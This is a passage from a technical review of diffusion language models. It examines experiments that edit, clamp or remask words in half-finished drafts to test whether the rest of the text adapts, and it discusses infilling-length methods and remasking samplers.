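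They also treat the result as evidence for a "distributed macrostate", meaning that the draft as a whole was committed to the keyword. This is harder to accept because the prompt still contains the instruction to use the keyword, so the model might have written it again even if nothing in the draft pointed towards it.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that the prompt alone could account for most of the returning keywords. Zhou and colleagues ran the model from a blank canvas without guidance, filling four positions per step. The text contained all the required keywords in 64% of runs with three keywords, 49% with four and 32% with five. If the keywords appeared independently of one another, each would appear in about 80% to 86% of runs (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 is about 0.64), not far below the 88% in the unguided runs with a replaced keyword. The comparison is rough, because the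 sampling schedules differed and the 100 prompts all came from successful runs.

The controls don't settle the matter. Zhou and colleagues also replaced or masked words that were not keywords, choosing them by when they had appeared, by confidence or at random. The keyword was present in 100% of the finished texts, which they take to rule out a general effect of editing the draft. But the keyword was still visible in these runs, so the copying rule almost guaranteed that result. Reporting how often the replaced word came back somewhere else would have been more useful. The prompt doesn't require such a word, so its return would be much better evidence that the rest of the draft had led the model to write it again.

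The experiment also doesn't show how well the text adapted to the competing word. The success test only checks whether the keyword appears as a whole word, so a text could pass even if the sentence around the edit made no sense.

The masking arm gives a rough idea of how often the copying rule preserves a word that the model wouldn't choose again. In the unaltered runs, the keyword always stayed in its original position. When that position was masked again and the rest of the half-finished draft was left unchanged, the model wrote the same word for only 71% to 73% of the prompts. For the others, it chose a different word and usually put the keyword at another position. In those cases, the original word had stayed in place because the sampler copied it forward. Masking a word again therefore tests whether the model would still choose it, which replacing the word can't test. Zhou and colleagues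 also used masking to rescue runs that were going to fail.

### Models in which any word can change

In a model that trains on uniform noise, random words do appear in drafts, and the zero in the derivation above disappears. Let a now be the probability that the noise has left a token alone, and K the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The noise produces the word v by accident with probability (1 − a)/K. For a large vocabulary, Bayes' rule gives approximately

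P(v is the original word | v is visible) = ap / (ap + (1 − a)/K).

Now p matters. If the network's estimates were exact and the rest of the draft stayed the same, this would also be the probability that an edit survives to the end of the run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a at 0.5, the results are:

| Probability of the edited word given the rest of the draft (p) | Probability that the edit survives |
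|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Any value, in a masked model | 100% |

Persistence here depends on how well the word fits its surroundings, but it is only weak evidence of a good fit. An edit with a chance of one in a thousand fits poorly, yet it nearly always survives, because random noise would produce that particular word even more rarely. If "26" survives in the pens example, we learn only that the prompt and the rest of the draft don't make it almost impossible. We learn more if the model replaces "26", because the surroundings must have made it very unlikely.

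An edited word also survives more often when the experimenter makes the edit later in the run. A word with a one-in-a-million chance survives 5% of the time at a = 0.5 but 31% at a = 0.9, because little noise is left late in the run and a visible word is more likely to be genuine. Persistence would rise in the same way for neutral edits made at the same steps, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model is becoming committed to its text.

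Some models combine both kinds of noise. Wang and colleagues' model starts generation from masks, but its training noise also swaps some words for random ones, so the sampler can replace a visible word without masking it first. The formula above applies to the visible words if a is the share of them that the noise left unchanged.

Wang and colleagues show a passage at the last two of 128 sampling steps. Between those steps, the sampler changed "in an COMM to ESPN's Scott" to "in an email to ESPN's Scott" and repaired two other stray tokens. It left "seventh deaf head coach" unchanged. The phrase is odd but grammatical, and a word needs only a little support from its context to stay in the draft.

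## Fixing words or spans and watching the rest adapt

Changing one word tests whether other words depended on it. Fixing a longer span, such as a phrase or a sentence, also tests whether the surrounding text adapts to its meaning. Researchers already study a task of this form, called infilling, in which a model receives the beginning and end of a passage and writes the middle, but they mostly measure the quality of the middle. An experimenter can turn infilling into a causal test by running it at least twice with different fixed text and comparing what the model writes each time.

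### Clamping at the start and clamping midway

Clamping a span before the first step has nearly the same effect as adding it to the prompt. A plain masked model processes the prompt and the canvas as one sequence of tokens. Both the prompt and the span stay fixed, so the model generates all the remaining words conditioned on them.

A span clamped midway has to share the canvas with words that the model wrote without it. Let w stand for the words already visible at that point and r for the words that will fill the remaining blanks. If the network's predictions were exact and the sampler filled one blank at a time, a finished text would have these probabilities:

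- Clamp at the start: P(w | prompt, span) × P(r | prompt, span, w)
- Clamp midway: P(w | prompt) × P(r | prompt, span, w)

Only the first factor differs. In the train example, suppose the experimenter wants "noon" in the fifth position. If "noon" is there from the start, the model would probably write "The train leaves at noon today". If the experimenter clamps "noon" at step 3, the draft is "□ train leaves □ noon tonight", and the model has two blanks left and no way to remove "tonight". It could write "The train leaves at noon tonight", which makes no sense, or "No train leaves at noon tonight", which makes sense but is a poor answer to the question. The midway clamp tests whether the model can fill the remaining blanks so that the new word fits with the old ones.

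Clamping a span at the start shows that the network uses the fixed text it reads. It can't show that drafts matter, because the clamp would have the same effect in a model whose drafts influenced later steps only through that span. To learn about the draft, the experimenter has to clamp the same span at several later steps and see when the rest of the text stops adapting to it.

### Which positions a model can hold fixed

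A masked model can work with any pattern of fixed positions because its random training masks cover all of them. With LLaDA's uniformly drawn masking rate, the probability of one particular pattern with k visible tokens in a text of L tokens is

1 / [(L + 1) × C(L, k)],

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of L. Every number of visible tokens is equally likely, and so is every arrangement of that number. In a six-word text, a given pattern with two visible words comes up once in 105 draws.

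Unbroken spans are rare among these patterns. Five visible words in a 20-word text form a single block only about once in a thousand draws. The network mostly learns from scattered words and has to generalise to blocks, which it seems to do fairly well. *PreDiff-LM* reports that a masked model filled a single gap covering half of a Wikipedia passage without any training on that task. It scored 14.8 on BLEU-4, a measure from 0 to 100 of the overlap with the original text in sequences of up to four words. A model built for infilling scored 11.5, and Sahoo and colleagues' masked model scored 9.8.

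Fine-tuning can narrow the range of mask patterns a model can handle. Developers usually fine-tune a chat model with masks only in the responses, as Nie and colleagues did with LLaDA. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) report in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* that this convention stops models from filling in missing parts of a prompt, and that masking both prompts and responses during fine-tuning gives them that ability. An experimenter who holds an answer fixed and asks such a model to write the question might therefore see no adaptation and wrongly conclude that the answer had no influence on the text around it.

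Continuous models need more work, because their samplers have no rule for copying a finished word. In Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, the state is a row of word vectors mixed with noise. At each step the network estimates the clean vectors and the sampler computes

next state = √s × estimated vectors + √(1 − s) × fresh noise,

where s rises from near 0 to near 1 during the run. This applies to every position. If an experimenter inserted the vector for "tonight" once, the next step would replace it with the network's own estimate. To hold the word, the program has to overwrite its position after every step with √s times the vector for "tonight" plus the right amount of noise.

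This makes an early clamp weaker than a prompt. While s is small, noise almost drowns out the fixed word, so the network can't read it clearly until later in the run. A developer can avoid the problem by training the network to accept some noise-free positions. (Li and colleagues also describe a "clamping trick", but this moves each estimated vector to the nearest word's vector and doesn't fix any particular word.)

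Diffusion-LM showed early on that a diffusion model could write text to fit both sides of a gap. Li and colleagues trained a model with 80 million parameters, small by current standards, on 98,000 five-sentence stories. Given the first and last sentences of a story, the model wrote a sentence to connect them. Most of the paper is about steering the model with a classifier, but infilling doesn't need one. In one example, the story opened with a dog that loved tennis balls and ended with the dog having stolen them all and "put it under there". The model wrote that the narrator found the lost balls underneath the bed.

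They compared the model with DELOREAN and COLD, two methods that adjust a left-to-right model's output to fit a given ending, and with an autoregressive model trained to generate the middle after being given the ending.

| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence only | 0.9 | 16.3 | 3.5 | – |
| DELOREAN | 1.6 | 19.1 | 7.9 | – |
| COLD | 1.8 | 19.5 | 10.7 | – |
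| Diffusion-LM | 7.1 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 0.37 |
| Autoregressive model trained for infilling | 6.7 | 27.0 | 26.9 | 0.39 |

All three automatic scores measure overlap with human-written sentences. Human raters found no significant difference between the last two systems. Li and colleagues generated several candidates for each story and kept the one most similar to the others, so the scores aren't those of a typical single run.

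These results suggest that infilling could work as a causal test, but the table lacks the comparison needed for one, which is Diffusion-LM's own scores without the ending or with a different ending. A high overlap score doesn't prove that the ending influenced the middle sentence, since the opening alone may suggest much of it.

### Measuring how far a clamp spreads

An experimenter can measure the immediate effect of a clamp with two calls to the network. The first call reads the draft without the clamp and gives a probability pᵢ(v) for each token v at each open position i. The second reads the draft with the clamp and gives p′ᵢ(v). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change at that position:

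Dᵢ = Σᵥ p′ᵢ(v) × log [p′ᵢ(v) / pᵢ(v)].

Dᵢ is zero if the prediction doesn't change and grows as the clamp makes previously unlikely words likely. Averaging Dᵢ over the open positions gives one number for spread, and plotting Dᵢ by distance from the clamp shows how far the effect reaches. The measurement involves no sampling, so there is no random variation to average out.

*Targeted Remasking* includes a small experiment of this kind. Lin Yao changed the word at X in "I went to [X] and visited the [mask] Tower" and recorded what LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter diffusion model, predicted at the mask. Yao used the results to argue for masking suspect words rather than overwriting them. The last column below gives a lower bound, in nats, on the KL divergence from the version with a blank at X. It is a lower bound because all the words without a reported probability are grouped together,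 which can only reduce the divergence.

| Word at X | Reported prediction at the mask | Divergence from the blank version |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Eiffel, 0.82 | 0 |
| France | Eiffel, 0.97 | at least 0.11 |
| banana | Eiffel, 0.33 | at least 0.58 |
| Japan | Tokyo, 0.91 | at least 1.28 |

For Japan, the bound follows from the fact that "Tokyo" can have had a probability of at most 0.18 while "Eiffel" had 0.82.

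The probabilities were measured, but only on a single sentence that Yao wrote for the test. They may also be too high. A later paper on the same method, *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026), shows the same test and labels the plot a "normalized top-5 distribution", which suggests that the probabilities of the five most likely words were rescaled to add up to 1. If so, the true probabilities are lower and the divergences in the table are only approximate.

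*Targeted Remasking* treats "Japan" as an error that misleads the model, because the intended word was "France". But someone who went to Japan could well have visited Tokyo Tower, so "Tokyo" is the right response in a test of whether text adapts to a clamp. "Banana" changed the prediction several times as much as "France" did, but not toward any other tower. KL divergence doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures the size of a change and not whether the new text fits. An experimenter also has to record which words became more likely, and decide before the run which ones would count as adaptation.

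The blank version isn't a neutral starting point either. With no country in the sentence, the model still gave "Eiffel" 0.82, presumably because the Eiffel Tower comes up so often in its training text. *Targeted Remasking* described a mask as carrying no semantic bias, but Yao dropped that claim in the later paper and wrote that a mask's effect depends on the context and the model. Comparing two clamps of similar length, such as "Japan" and "France", is safer than comparing a clamp with a blank.

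A change in one prediction may fade or grow over the remaining steps, so the experimenter also needs to measure the effect on the finished text. Counting the positions that differ works badly for long spans, because one word added near the beginning shifts every later word, and they all count as changed even if the two texts say the same thing. A better measure is the follow rate, which is the share of finished texts that contain a fact implied by the clamp, minus the share that contain it after a neutral clamp. For the tower sentence, the fact could be that the traveller later pays in yen.

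When the clamp doesn't imply a single checkable fact, the experimenter can ask how well it fits its new surroundings:

fit gain = log P(span | text written around it) − log P(span | text from the paired run without it).

A separate language model should supply these probabilities so that the tested model isn't scoring its own output. If the surrounding text has adapted to the span, the span should be more probable there than in text written without it, which would make the fit gain positive.

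A model may also try to remove an unrelated word but keep a plausible falsehood. Yu and colleagues retrained LLaDA on noisy mixtures and tested on 100 texts how it handled wrong words in a single prediction. It corrected many random words and left more than 98% of the clean words unchanged, but it mostly preserved factual or semantic substitutions. So a false but plausible span may survive without being clamped, even in a model that can change visible words.

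### When the gap is the wrong size

A model may fail to fit its text to a fixed word or span because it has too many or too few blanks to fill. A masked model must put exactly one token in each blank, while a person filling a gap can write as much as they like. Research on infilling in 2026 found that having the wrong number of blanks accounts for a large share of failures.

Liu, Yang and Su (2026), in *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly*, removed a line from short Python programs and asked diffusion models to restore it. They counted an answer as correct if the whole program passed its tests. The LLaDA base model solved 87.6% of the problems when the number of masks matched the length of the original line, 9.5 tokens on average. It averaged 44.5% when the number was fixed at 4, 8, 16 or 32. In one case, four masks cut the line short, and 16 led the model to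 add code that could divide by zero. The model wrote the correct line when given ten masks, the right number.

Part of the gap between 44.5% and 87.6% may come from the length itself being a hint, since knowing that a line has ten tokens rules out many wrong lines. But the models could often write a correct line and had too little or too much room for it.

Liu and colleagues also found that the network's first predictions contain information about the right length. Before the sampler filled any blanks, they took the probability of the top guess for each blank and averaged these. The average tends to peak when the number of blanks is close to the length of the original line. It also falls steadily as the number of blanks grows, which can hide the peak, so they divided it by a curve fitted to that decline. Their method, CAL, starts from a given number of blanks and tries larger and smaller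 numbers until this corrected score stops improving.

| Masks at the start | Problems solved with that number | Problems solved after CAL's search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.7% | 70.4% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 73.6% |
| 16 | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| 32 | 49.0% | 52.6% |

The largest improvement was from 22.7% to 70.4%, which the paper's abstract reports as a gain of "up to 47.7%", meaning percentage points. Without the correction for length, the same search reached only 35.8% from four masks. The gains on ordinary prose were smaller, at most 8.5 points on BLEU-2, the two-word version of the overlap score. Liu and colleagues say this is because a gap in prose often has good completions of several lengths.

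CAL's result still depends on its starting length. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence with a method called PILL. It puts a single mask in the gap and uses a small extra network, trained to predict the right length from the main network's activations at and around that mask. PILL then fills gaps of several nearby lengths in parallel and keeps the best result. On the single-line problems, the same LLaDA model solved 71.4% with PILL, compared with 64.7% with CAL and 44.7% with fixed lengths, both averaged over the four starting lengths. Across five models, PILL beat CAL by an average of 4.8 points on code and 6.0 BLEU-2 points on prose. However, CAL did slightly better on the single-line problems with the chat version of LLaDA, at 69.8% against 67.9%.

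Xu and colleagues give an example of how easily a lack of space can look like bad reasoning. One person has 13 books, another has 23, and the model must fill in how many they have together. LLaDA uses one token per digit, so the answer, 36, needs two. With two blanks, the model wrote "36". The researchers then gave it one blank but numbered the positions as if there were two. It wrote "3" when the missing position came after the blank and "6" when it came before. An automatic grader would mark either answer as an arithmetic mistake, even though each digit is correct for its position.

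PILL's way of choosing among its candidates is also relevant to the fit gain described above. It combines the probability of the new text with the probability of the text after the gap given the new text. This choice solved 71.4% of the single-line problems, while a random choice among the same candidates solved 51.6% and a perfect choice would have solved 81.9%. Selecting by this kind of score therefore finds much of the text that fits, but misses a fair amount.

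These length effects matter most for midway clamps. A half-finished draft has many gaps, and the number of blanks in each suited the text the model was writing before the clamp. A new span may need an extra word in one gap and one fewer in another, and a plain masked model can't make either change. CAL handles only a single gap, and Liu and colleagues leave texts with several gaps to future work. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary runs of DiffusionGemma, another diffusion language model. The model sometimes settled on a wrong answer before it had finished its reasoning. This was common when a different answer would have required the surrounding text to shift by a token, though it also happened when no shift was needed.

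An experimenter can reduce the problem by giving the targeted and neutral spans the same number of tokens and repeating the test with a few more or fewer blanks beside the clamp. If the text fits the clamp at any of these sizes, the earlier failure came from having the wrong number of blanks. If it never fits, the words already written are a more likely cause.

### False evidence in a half-written draft

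Few published experiments fix a false or contradictory passage in a half-written draft. Zhou and colleagues' competing keyword was only a single word. Liao and Li (2026) ran the most direct test in *The Answer Is Not the State*. They divided the canvas into slots for evidence, the model's reasoning and its answer. Partway through the run, they wrote a passage into the evidence slot and held it fixed until the end.

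Each question had three passages: one with correct evidence, one supporting a particular wrong answer, and one stating that the evidence was missing. Spacer tokens after the shorter passages kept the passage slot a fixed size, so the model had the same number of blanks to fill in each run. The three runs were identical until the passage was inserted.

The first experiment varied when the evidence arrived on 50 arithmetic problems, using 32 denoising steps. When it arrived at step 2, Dream had not yet written its answer in 78% of runs, and correct evidence raised its accuracy by 36 points compared with the missing-evidence message. By step 20, only 16% of its answers were still unwritten and the gain had fallen to zero. In the 395 cases from Dream and LLaDA where the answer was already written, it was the same under all three passages, as the copying rule guarantees.

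The open answers are more informative. Sorting runs by whether the answer was open doesn't bias the comparison, because the three versions had not yet diverged. Correct evidence raised Dream's accuracy by 33.7 points in the open runs but lowered LLaDA's by 11.9. LLaDA's figure is uncertain because only 11 of its 50 answers were open even at step 2, but it doesn't suggest that a blank answer position was enough for LLaDA to use the new evidence.

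To identify the obstacle, Liao and Li used 150 multiple-choice questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. They supplied the evidence at step 20, after Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA (a newer version of LLaDA) had all written their answers. At step 24, the researchers masked either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, and let the model fill the blanks again.

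With the correct evidence clamped, the models answered 41.3% of questions correctly when nothing was masked, 55.6% when the answer was masked, and 96.7% when both the answer and the reasoning were masked. With false evidence and both parts masked, accuracy fell to 8.7%, and 90.0% of answers matched the false evidence. Changing the clamped passage from true to false therefore lowered accuracy by 88 points when the old reasoning was masked, but the reported effects imply a drop of only about 18 points when it stayed. The models adapted their answers to the clamped passage, but the text already on the canvas prevented most of the change.

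This outcome concerns only the answer, not whether the whole text is coherent. When the old reasoning stays, the finished canvas can contain evidence and reasoning that contradict each other, with no blanks between them where the model could resolve the conflict. The answer then depends on which of the two influences the model's prediction more.

Masking both the reasoning and the answer leaves only the evidence visible on the canvas, so the run effectively restarts with the evidence clamped. If a clamp at the start is equivalent to a longer prompt, this should work about as well as putting the evidence in the prompt and generating the whole response again. Liao and Li compared the two methods on 100 questions with short written answers. The first three columns of results below come from runs with the evidence clamped on the canvas or placed in the prompt, and all figures are for correct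 evidence.

| Model | Old reasoning kept, answer masked | Reasoning and answer masked | Evidence in the prompt, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| LLaDA | 8% | 54% | 57% |
| iLLaDA | 4% | 67% | 70% |

The last two columns differ by no more than three points in any model, which is well within the noise for 100 questions. The clamp and the prompt had nearly the same effect here, even though the clamped runs had only the last quarter of the steps to write the text.

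Dream behaved differently on these questions than on the multiple-choice ones. It used the late evidence equally well with or without its old reasoning in place. It also followed a false passage about as often, giving the planted wrong answer in 44% of runs with the old reasoning and 46% without it. LLaDA and iLLaDA gave the planted answer in only 2% of runs with the old reasoning in place, but in 27% and 46% when the experimenters masked the reasoning as well as the answer. The same late clamp can therefore control the answer in one masked model and have almost no effect in another, even when the answer is blank in both.

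## Masking written words again and regenerating them

Liao and Li chose by hand which parts of the canvas to mask a second time. A sampler can also turn some visible words back into blanks at each step of a run and fill them again later. This needs no extra training and lets the model replace an edited word. But the sampler can remove a good word as easily as a bad one, so the experimenter has to check what the model writes in the blank.

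### A sampler that masks its own words

In *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) add one setting to the plain sampler: the probability s that a step masks a visible token again. They call the result ReMDM ("remasking diffusion model").

Masking words again slows the filling of the canvas, so the sampler has to fill blanks faster to compensate. Suppose a step should raise the visible fraction from a to a′, and let f be the probability that it fills a given blank. A share 1 − s of the visible positions stays visible, and a share f of the blanks becomes visible. The expected visible fraction after the step is therefore

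(1 − s)a + f(1 − a).

Setting this equal to a′ and solving for f gives

f = (a′ − (1 − s)a) / (1 − a).

With s = 0, this is the plain sampler's rule. When a step raises the visible fraction from 0.5 to 0.6 with s = 0.02, f is (0.6 − 0.49)/0.5 = 0.22, compared with 0.2 in the plain sampler. On a canvas of 100 positions, this step masks on average one of the 50 visible words and fills 11 of the 50 blanks, leaving 60 words visible.

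Since f can't be greater than 1, s can't be greater than (1 − a′)/a. At the last step a′ is 1, so this limit is zero and the sampler masks nothing, which keeps blanks out of the finished text.

The sampler can work with an existing model because it balances masking and filling. Wang and colleagues prove that each word is still visible with probability a at every step, just as in training, so the network receives the same mix of words and blanks. They also find that a model trained specifically for remasking reaches about the same perplexity as a plain one. The proof assumes that the visible words are correct, but some words in a real draft may be wrong.

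To test the sampler, Wang and colleagues had Sahoo and colleagues' masked model write 1,024-token passages without a prompt. They scored the passages with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human texts in quality and variety. Human text scores 1.

| Sampling steps | Plain sampler | ReMDM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.042 | 0.403 |
| 2,048 | 0.037 | 0.610 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.656 |

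An autoregressive model with the same architecture scored 0.760. The plain sampler did no better with more steps, since it writes each word only once. Two earlier remasking methods, which Wang and colleagues show to be special cases of ReMDM, scored at most 0.294.

The gains on LLaDA were much smaller. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three numbers to reach a fourth, the share of correct answers rose from 45.2% to 46.1%. On questions about common misconceptions, the model's answers moved slightly closer to the correct answers and further from the wrong ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither benchmark shows what happened to individual errors.

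Wang and colleagues used MAUVE because generative perplexity can be misleading for samplers of this kind. They could lower perplexity as far as they liked by tuning how the sampler masks words, but the text lost variety. A passage that repeated the word "love" scored 1.5, far better than human text, which scored 14.8. A fall in perplexity after remasking therefore doesn't show that the model repaired anything, because the model may have replaced unusual but correct words with more predictable ones.

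### Why a vanished error proves little

Suppose an experimenter plants a wrong word with 50 steps left, and s is 0.02. Leaving aside the last step, where s has to be zero, the probability that the sampler never masks the word is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The sampler has about a 64% chance of masking any given visible word at least once, regardless of what the word is or how well it fits.

The network matters only when the sampler fills the blank. Let p be the probability that it writes the same word again, and suppose for simplicity that p stays the same for the rest of the run. The word at the end is either the one that the sampler never masked or the last one it wrote, so

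persistence ≈ 0.36 + 0.64p.

Here are invented values for the pens example, in which the draft contains "4 boxes of 6 pens make 24 pens" and the experimenter changes "24" to "26".

| Word in the draft | Probability that the model writes it again (p) | Still there at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "24", before the edit | 0.95 | 97% |
| "make" | 0.40 | 62% |
| "26", after the edit | 0.01 | 37% |

The planted error disappears in 63% of runs, and "make" disappears in 38%, although nothing was wrong with it. The model could have written "contain" or "hold" just as well, so a word's disappearance doesn't by itself show error correction. If "24" had disappeared as often as "26", the sampler would simply have been scrambling the draft.

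The removal of a planted error proves nothing unless the sampler regenerates correct words after masking them and doesn't regenerate wrong ones. The experimenter should therefore compare the return rates, which are 95% for "24" and 1% for "26". Recording what the sampler writes each time it fills that position measures these rates directly. Persistence rates hide most of the difference when s is small, because many words survive without the sampler ever masking them.

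Even the return rate can be misleading when two words depend on each other. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that could begin a sentence with "They sell" or "She sells" but fills both positions at once and writes "She sell". If the sampler masks the second word, the model will probably write "sells". If it masks the first, the model will probably write "They". Both changes repair the sentence, but an experimenter who had planted "She" and checked only that position would count the first change as a failure and the second as a repair.

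The assumption that p stays the same also becomes doubtful once the model has written later text that depends on the error. If the draft contains "26 pens" and later "21 pens are left", the second number makes the first more probable, so the model may well write "26" again if only that number is masked. To escape such a mistake, the sampler has to mask both numbers at the same time.

That happens less often than one might expect. In their runs of 1,024 steps or more, Wang and colleagues first let the plain sampler fill 90% of the canvas. For the next half of the steps they held the visible fraction at 0.9, with s = 0.02, so that the sampler kept masking words and writing new ones. Only then did it fill the remaining blanks. While the visible fraction is constant, the fill probability is

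f = (0.9 − 0.98 × 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.18.

A word therefore stays visible for 50 steps on average, then stays masked for between five and six. In the 512 remasking steps of a 1,024-step run, the sampler writes each position about nine times, so almost no planted word can survive unless the model chooses it again. But the probability that two particular words are both masked at any step is only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and for three words it is 0.1%. Over 512 steps, two dependent words are masked together for about five steps on average, and three for about half a step. An error with several consequences could therefore survive a long run, even if the model would correct it at once with all the affected words masked together. The results from Liao and Li are consistent with this, since correct evidence helped far more when they masked the old reasoning along with the answer.

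### Random and confidence-based selection

Choosing words at random wastes effort on good ones, so it seems sensible to mask the doubtful words more often. Wang and colleagues try this by storing a score for each visible word, the probability that the network gave it when the sampler wrote it. If cᵢ is the score of word i, the sampler masks that word with probability

sᵢ = s × exp(−cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−cⱼ),

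where the sum runs over the visible words.

The preference for masking doubtful words is quite weak. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so one word can be at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be masked as another. A word written with a probability of 0.05 is about 2.5 times as likely to be masked as one written with a probability of 0.95.

The formula also reduces the number of words masked, because the probabilities sᵢ add up to s. With 100 visible words and s = 0.02, the random rule masks two words per step on average, while the confidence rule masks one word every 50 steps. At the same s, the two rules therefore differ in how many words they mask as well as which ones. A fair test needs a larger s for the confidence rule, so that both mask about the same number.

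The stored scores create a further problem for an experimenter who edits drafts. The sampler never wrote "26", so there is no stored probability for it. If the program keeps the score of "24", say 0.95, the sampler will treat the planted error as a high-confidence word. If the experimenter enters a low score instead, the sampler will mask the error more often, but only because the experimenter chose that score. One solution is to store the probability that the network gives "26" when that position is masked. The program also has to save and restore the scores together with the canvas.

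Even for the model's own words, a score can be out of date because it reflects the few words that were visible when the sampler wrote the word. A wrong word may have looked very likely at that point. Training a model to judge visible words in their current context is another option, but it loses the advantage of using an existing model unchanged.

Wang and colleagues report that confidence-based selection improved their results on small molecules, which their model generates as strings of up to 32 tokens. Their best setting for molecules combined it with an s of 90% of the permitted maximum. The results on ordinary text in the table above used the random rule. These experiments don't show which rule is better for language, or whether either removes planted errors more selectively.

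### Reopening words in failed runs

The best evidence on whether the choice of words matters comes from Zhou and colleagues, who masked written words again in runs that were heading for failure. Their prompts required the text to have a property that a program could check, such as certain keywords or a certain length. They call a run "collapse" if the draft had a good chance of success at some point and then lost it, and "hopeless" if the chance stayed low throughout. They used all 196 collapse prompts from their larger survey and a sample of 200 hopeless ones.

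They saved two drafts from each run, one halfway from the start to the commitment horizon and one three steps after the committor peaked. In each draft they masked one or three written words, then let the guided sampler finish the text ten times. As a control, they also continued the same drafts without masking any written words again.

Reopening three words at the earlier point raised success from 36.9% to 54.5% in the collapse group (17.6 points) and from 9.1% to 24.3% in the hopeless group (15.2 points). Reopening worked about equally well whether or not the run had ever been close to success. This contradicts an earlier test by the same researchers, on only ten prompts, in which the type of failure seemed to determine what would help.

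Although the drafts came from failed runs, more than a third of the fresh control continuations in the collapse group succeeded with the draft unchanged, so the committor q was about 0.37. These drafts had not determined the outcome, and many of the original failures were partly due to chance later in the run. Without the control group, an experimenter might have credited reopening with the whole 54.5%.

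Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which words to mask again and regenerate. The one that uses the most computation estimates how much the committor would change if each word were masked, which takes many continuations. A shortened version of this estimate uses about an eighth as much computation. The others don't run any continuations. The table shows the results when three words are regenerated, for both kinds of failure combined.

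| How the words were chosen | Success, earlier point | Success, later point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reopened | 23% | 20% |
| Estimated effect on the committor | 39% | 34% |
| Shortened committor estimate | 41% | 31% |
| Score of the draft with each word left out | 40% | 30% |
| Disagreement between guided and unguided predictions | 37% | 26% |
| Confidence when the sampler wrote the word | 38% | 35% |

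At the earlier point in the run, the confidence rule, which takes the least compute, did almost as well as the committor, which takes the most. Zhou and colleagues compared the two directly in eight combinations of failure type, point in the run and number of words. They found no clear difference in six. Confidence was ahead by 5.6 points in one of the other two, and the committor was ahead by 3.6 points in the other.

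When reopening a single word, the two rules chose the same one in only 14% to 36% of cases, but they recovered about the same number of runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reopening a written position matters, but the choice of position doesn't.

That makes the result hard to use as evidence that particular words caused the failures. If one bad word had been blocking each run, a rule that found it should have clearly beaten a rule that usually picked another. Perhaps several words contributed to each failure. Or perhaps the words were harmless, and the three extra blanks helped by giving the model three more places to put a missing keyword. Every continuation used guidance, so the extra blanks also gave guidance more predictions to influence.

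Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. Reopening the words that a rule ranks as least harmful would show how much of the gain comes from extra blanks alone. None of the five rules picks words at random, so the study can't show how much an informed choice adds. Reopening every written word would show whether the rest of the draft was worth keeping. Zhou and colleagues ran the second comparison but don't report its results.

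The study also shows how easily remasking can distort a comparison. The original program gave each continuation just enough steps to fill the blanks in the unaltered draft. When it reopened three words, it finished with three positions still masked, and the software that turns tokens into text silently dropped them. The reopened texts therefore had gaps, while the control texts were complete. Correcting the fault changed success rates by only 1.5 points on average, but it reversed the finding on fluency. After the correction, the reopened texts at the earlier point in the collapse group had a perplexity of 183, compared with 264 for the control texts. Anyone who masks words in a saved draft should check that the sampler has enough steps left to fill them.

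### Masking a finished text and regenerating it

A forward-backward experiment starts with a finished text. The experimenter masks a chosen share of it at random and has the model fill the blanks. Repeating this many times with new masks shows which words tend to come back and which tend to change together.

Researchers first used the method on images, adding noise to a finished picture and then removing it. Earlier work had inspected individual pictures, but *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) measured the changes across about 100,000 of them. A little noise changes only small details. Above a certain noise level, the subject of the picture is likely to change too, although some of the old details remain.

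Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*. They took 300 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles and used Sahoo and colleagues' masked model to regenerate them. For each share of masked tokens, they drew 50 random sets of masks per passage.

The share of words that change would reveal little about how the words depend on each other, so they measured whether pairs of words change together. Each token gets a score of +1 if it differs from the original and −1 if it is the same. The correlation between positions i and j is the average product of their scores minus the product of their averages, which works out as

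Cᵢⱼ = 4 × [P(both change) − P(i changes) × P(j changes)].

Suppose each of two words changes in half of the regenerated texts. If they change independently, both change in a quarter of the texts and C is 0. If they always change together, both change in half of the texts and C is 4 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 1.

Adding up these correlations gives a single number for the whole passage, which physicists call the susceptibility:

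χ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ.

χ is roughly the size of the blocks in which words change. If every word changes independently, χ is 1. If words change in separate blocks of five, where either all five change or none do, χ is 5. For text, Sclocchi and colleagues counted only pairs up to ten tokens apart. They had masked a fixed number of tokens in each passage, so masking one token made the others slightly less likely to be masked. Added up over long distances, these small effects could have distorted the total.

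One passage, about American soldiers under attack in the Korean War, gives an idea of what happens at each level.

| Share masked | Examples of what changed in the regenerated passage |
|---|---|
| 30% | "Twenty" attacks became "10", and air strikes that "never came" became air support that "still came" |
| 50% | September became March, and the attackers threw bottles instead of grenades |
| 70% | North Koreans became "North Americans", joined by farm crews and miners |
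| 90% | The passage was about the excavation of a burial site |

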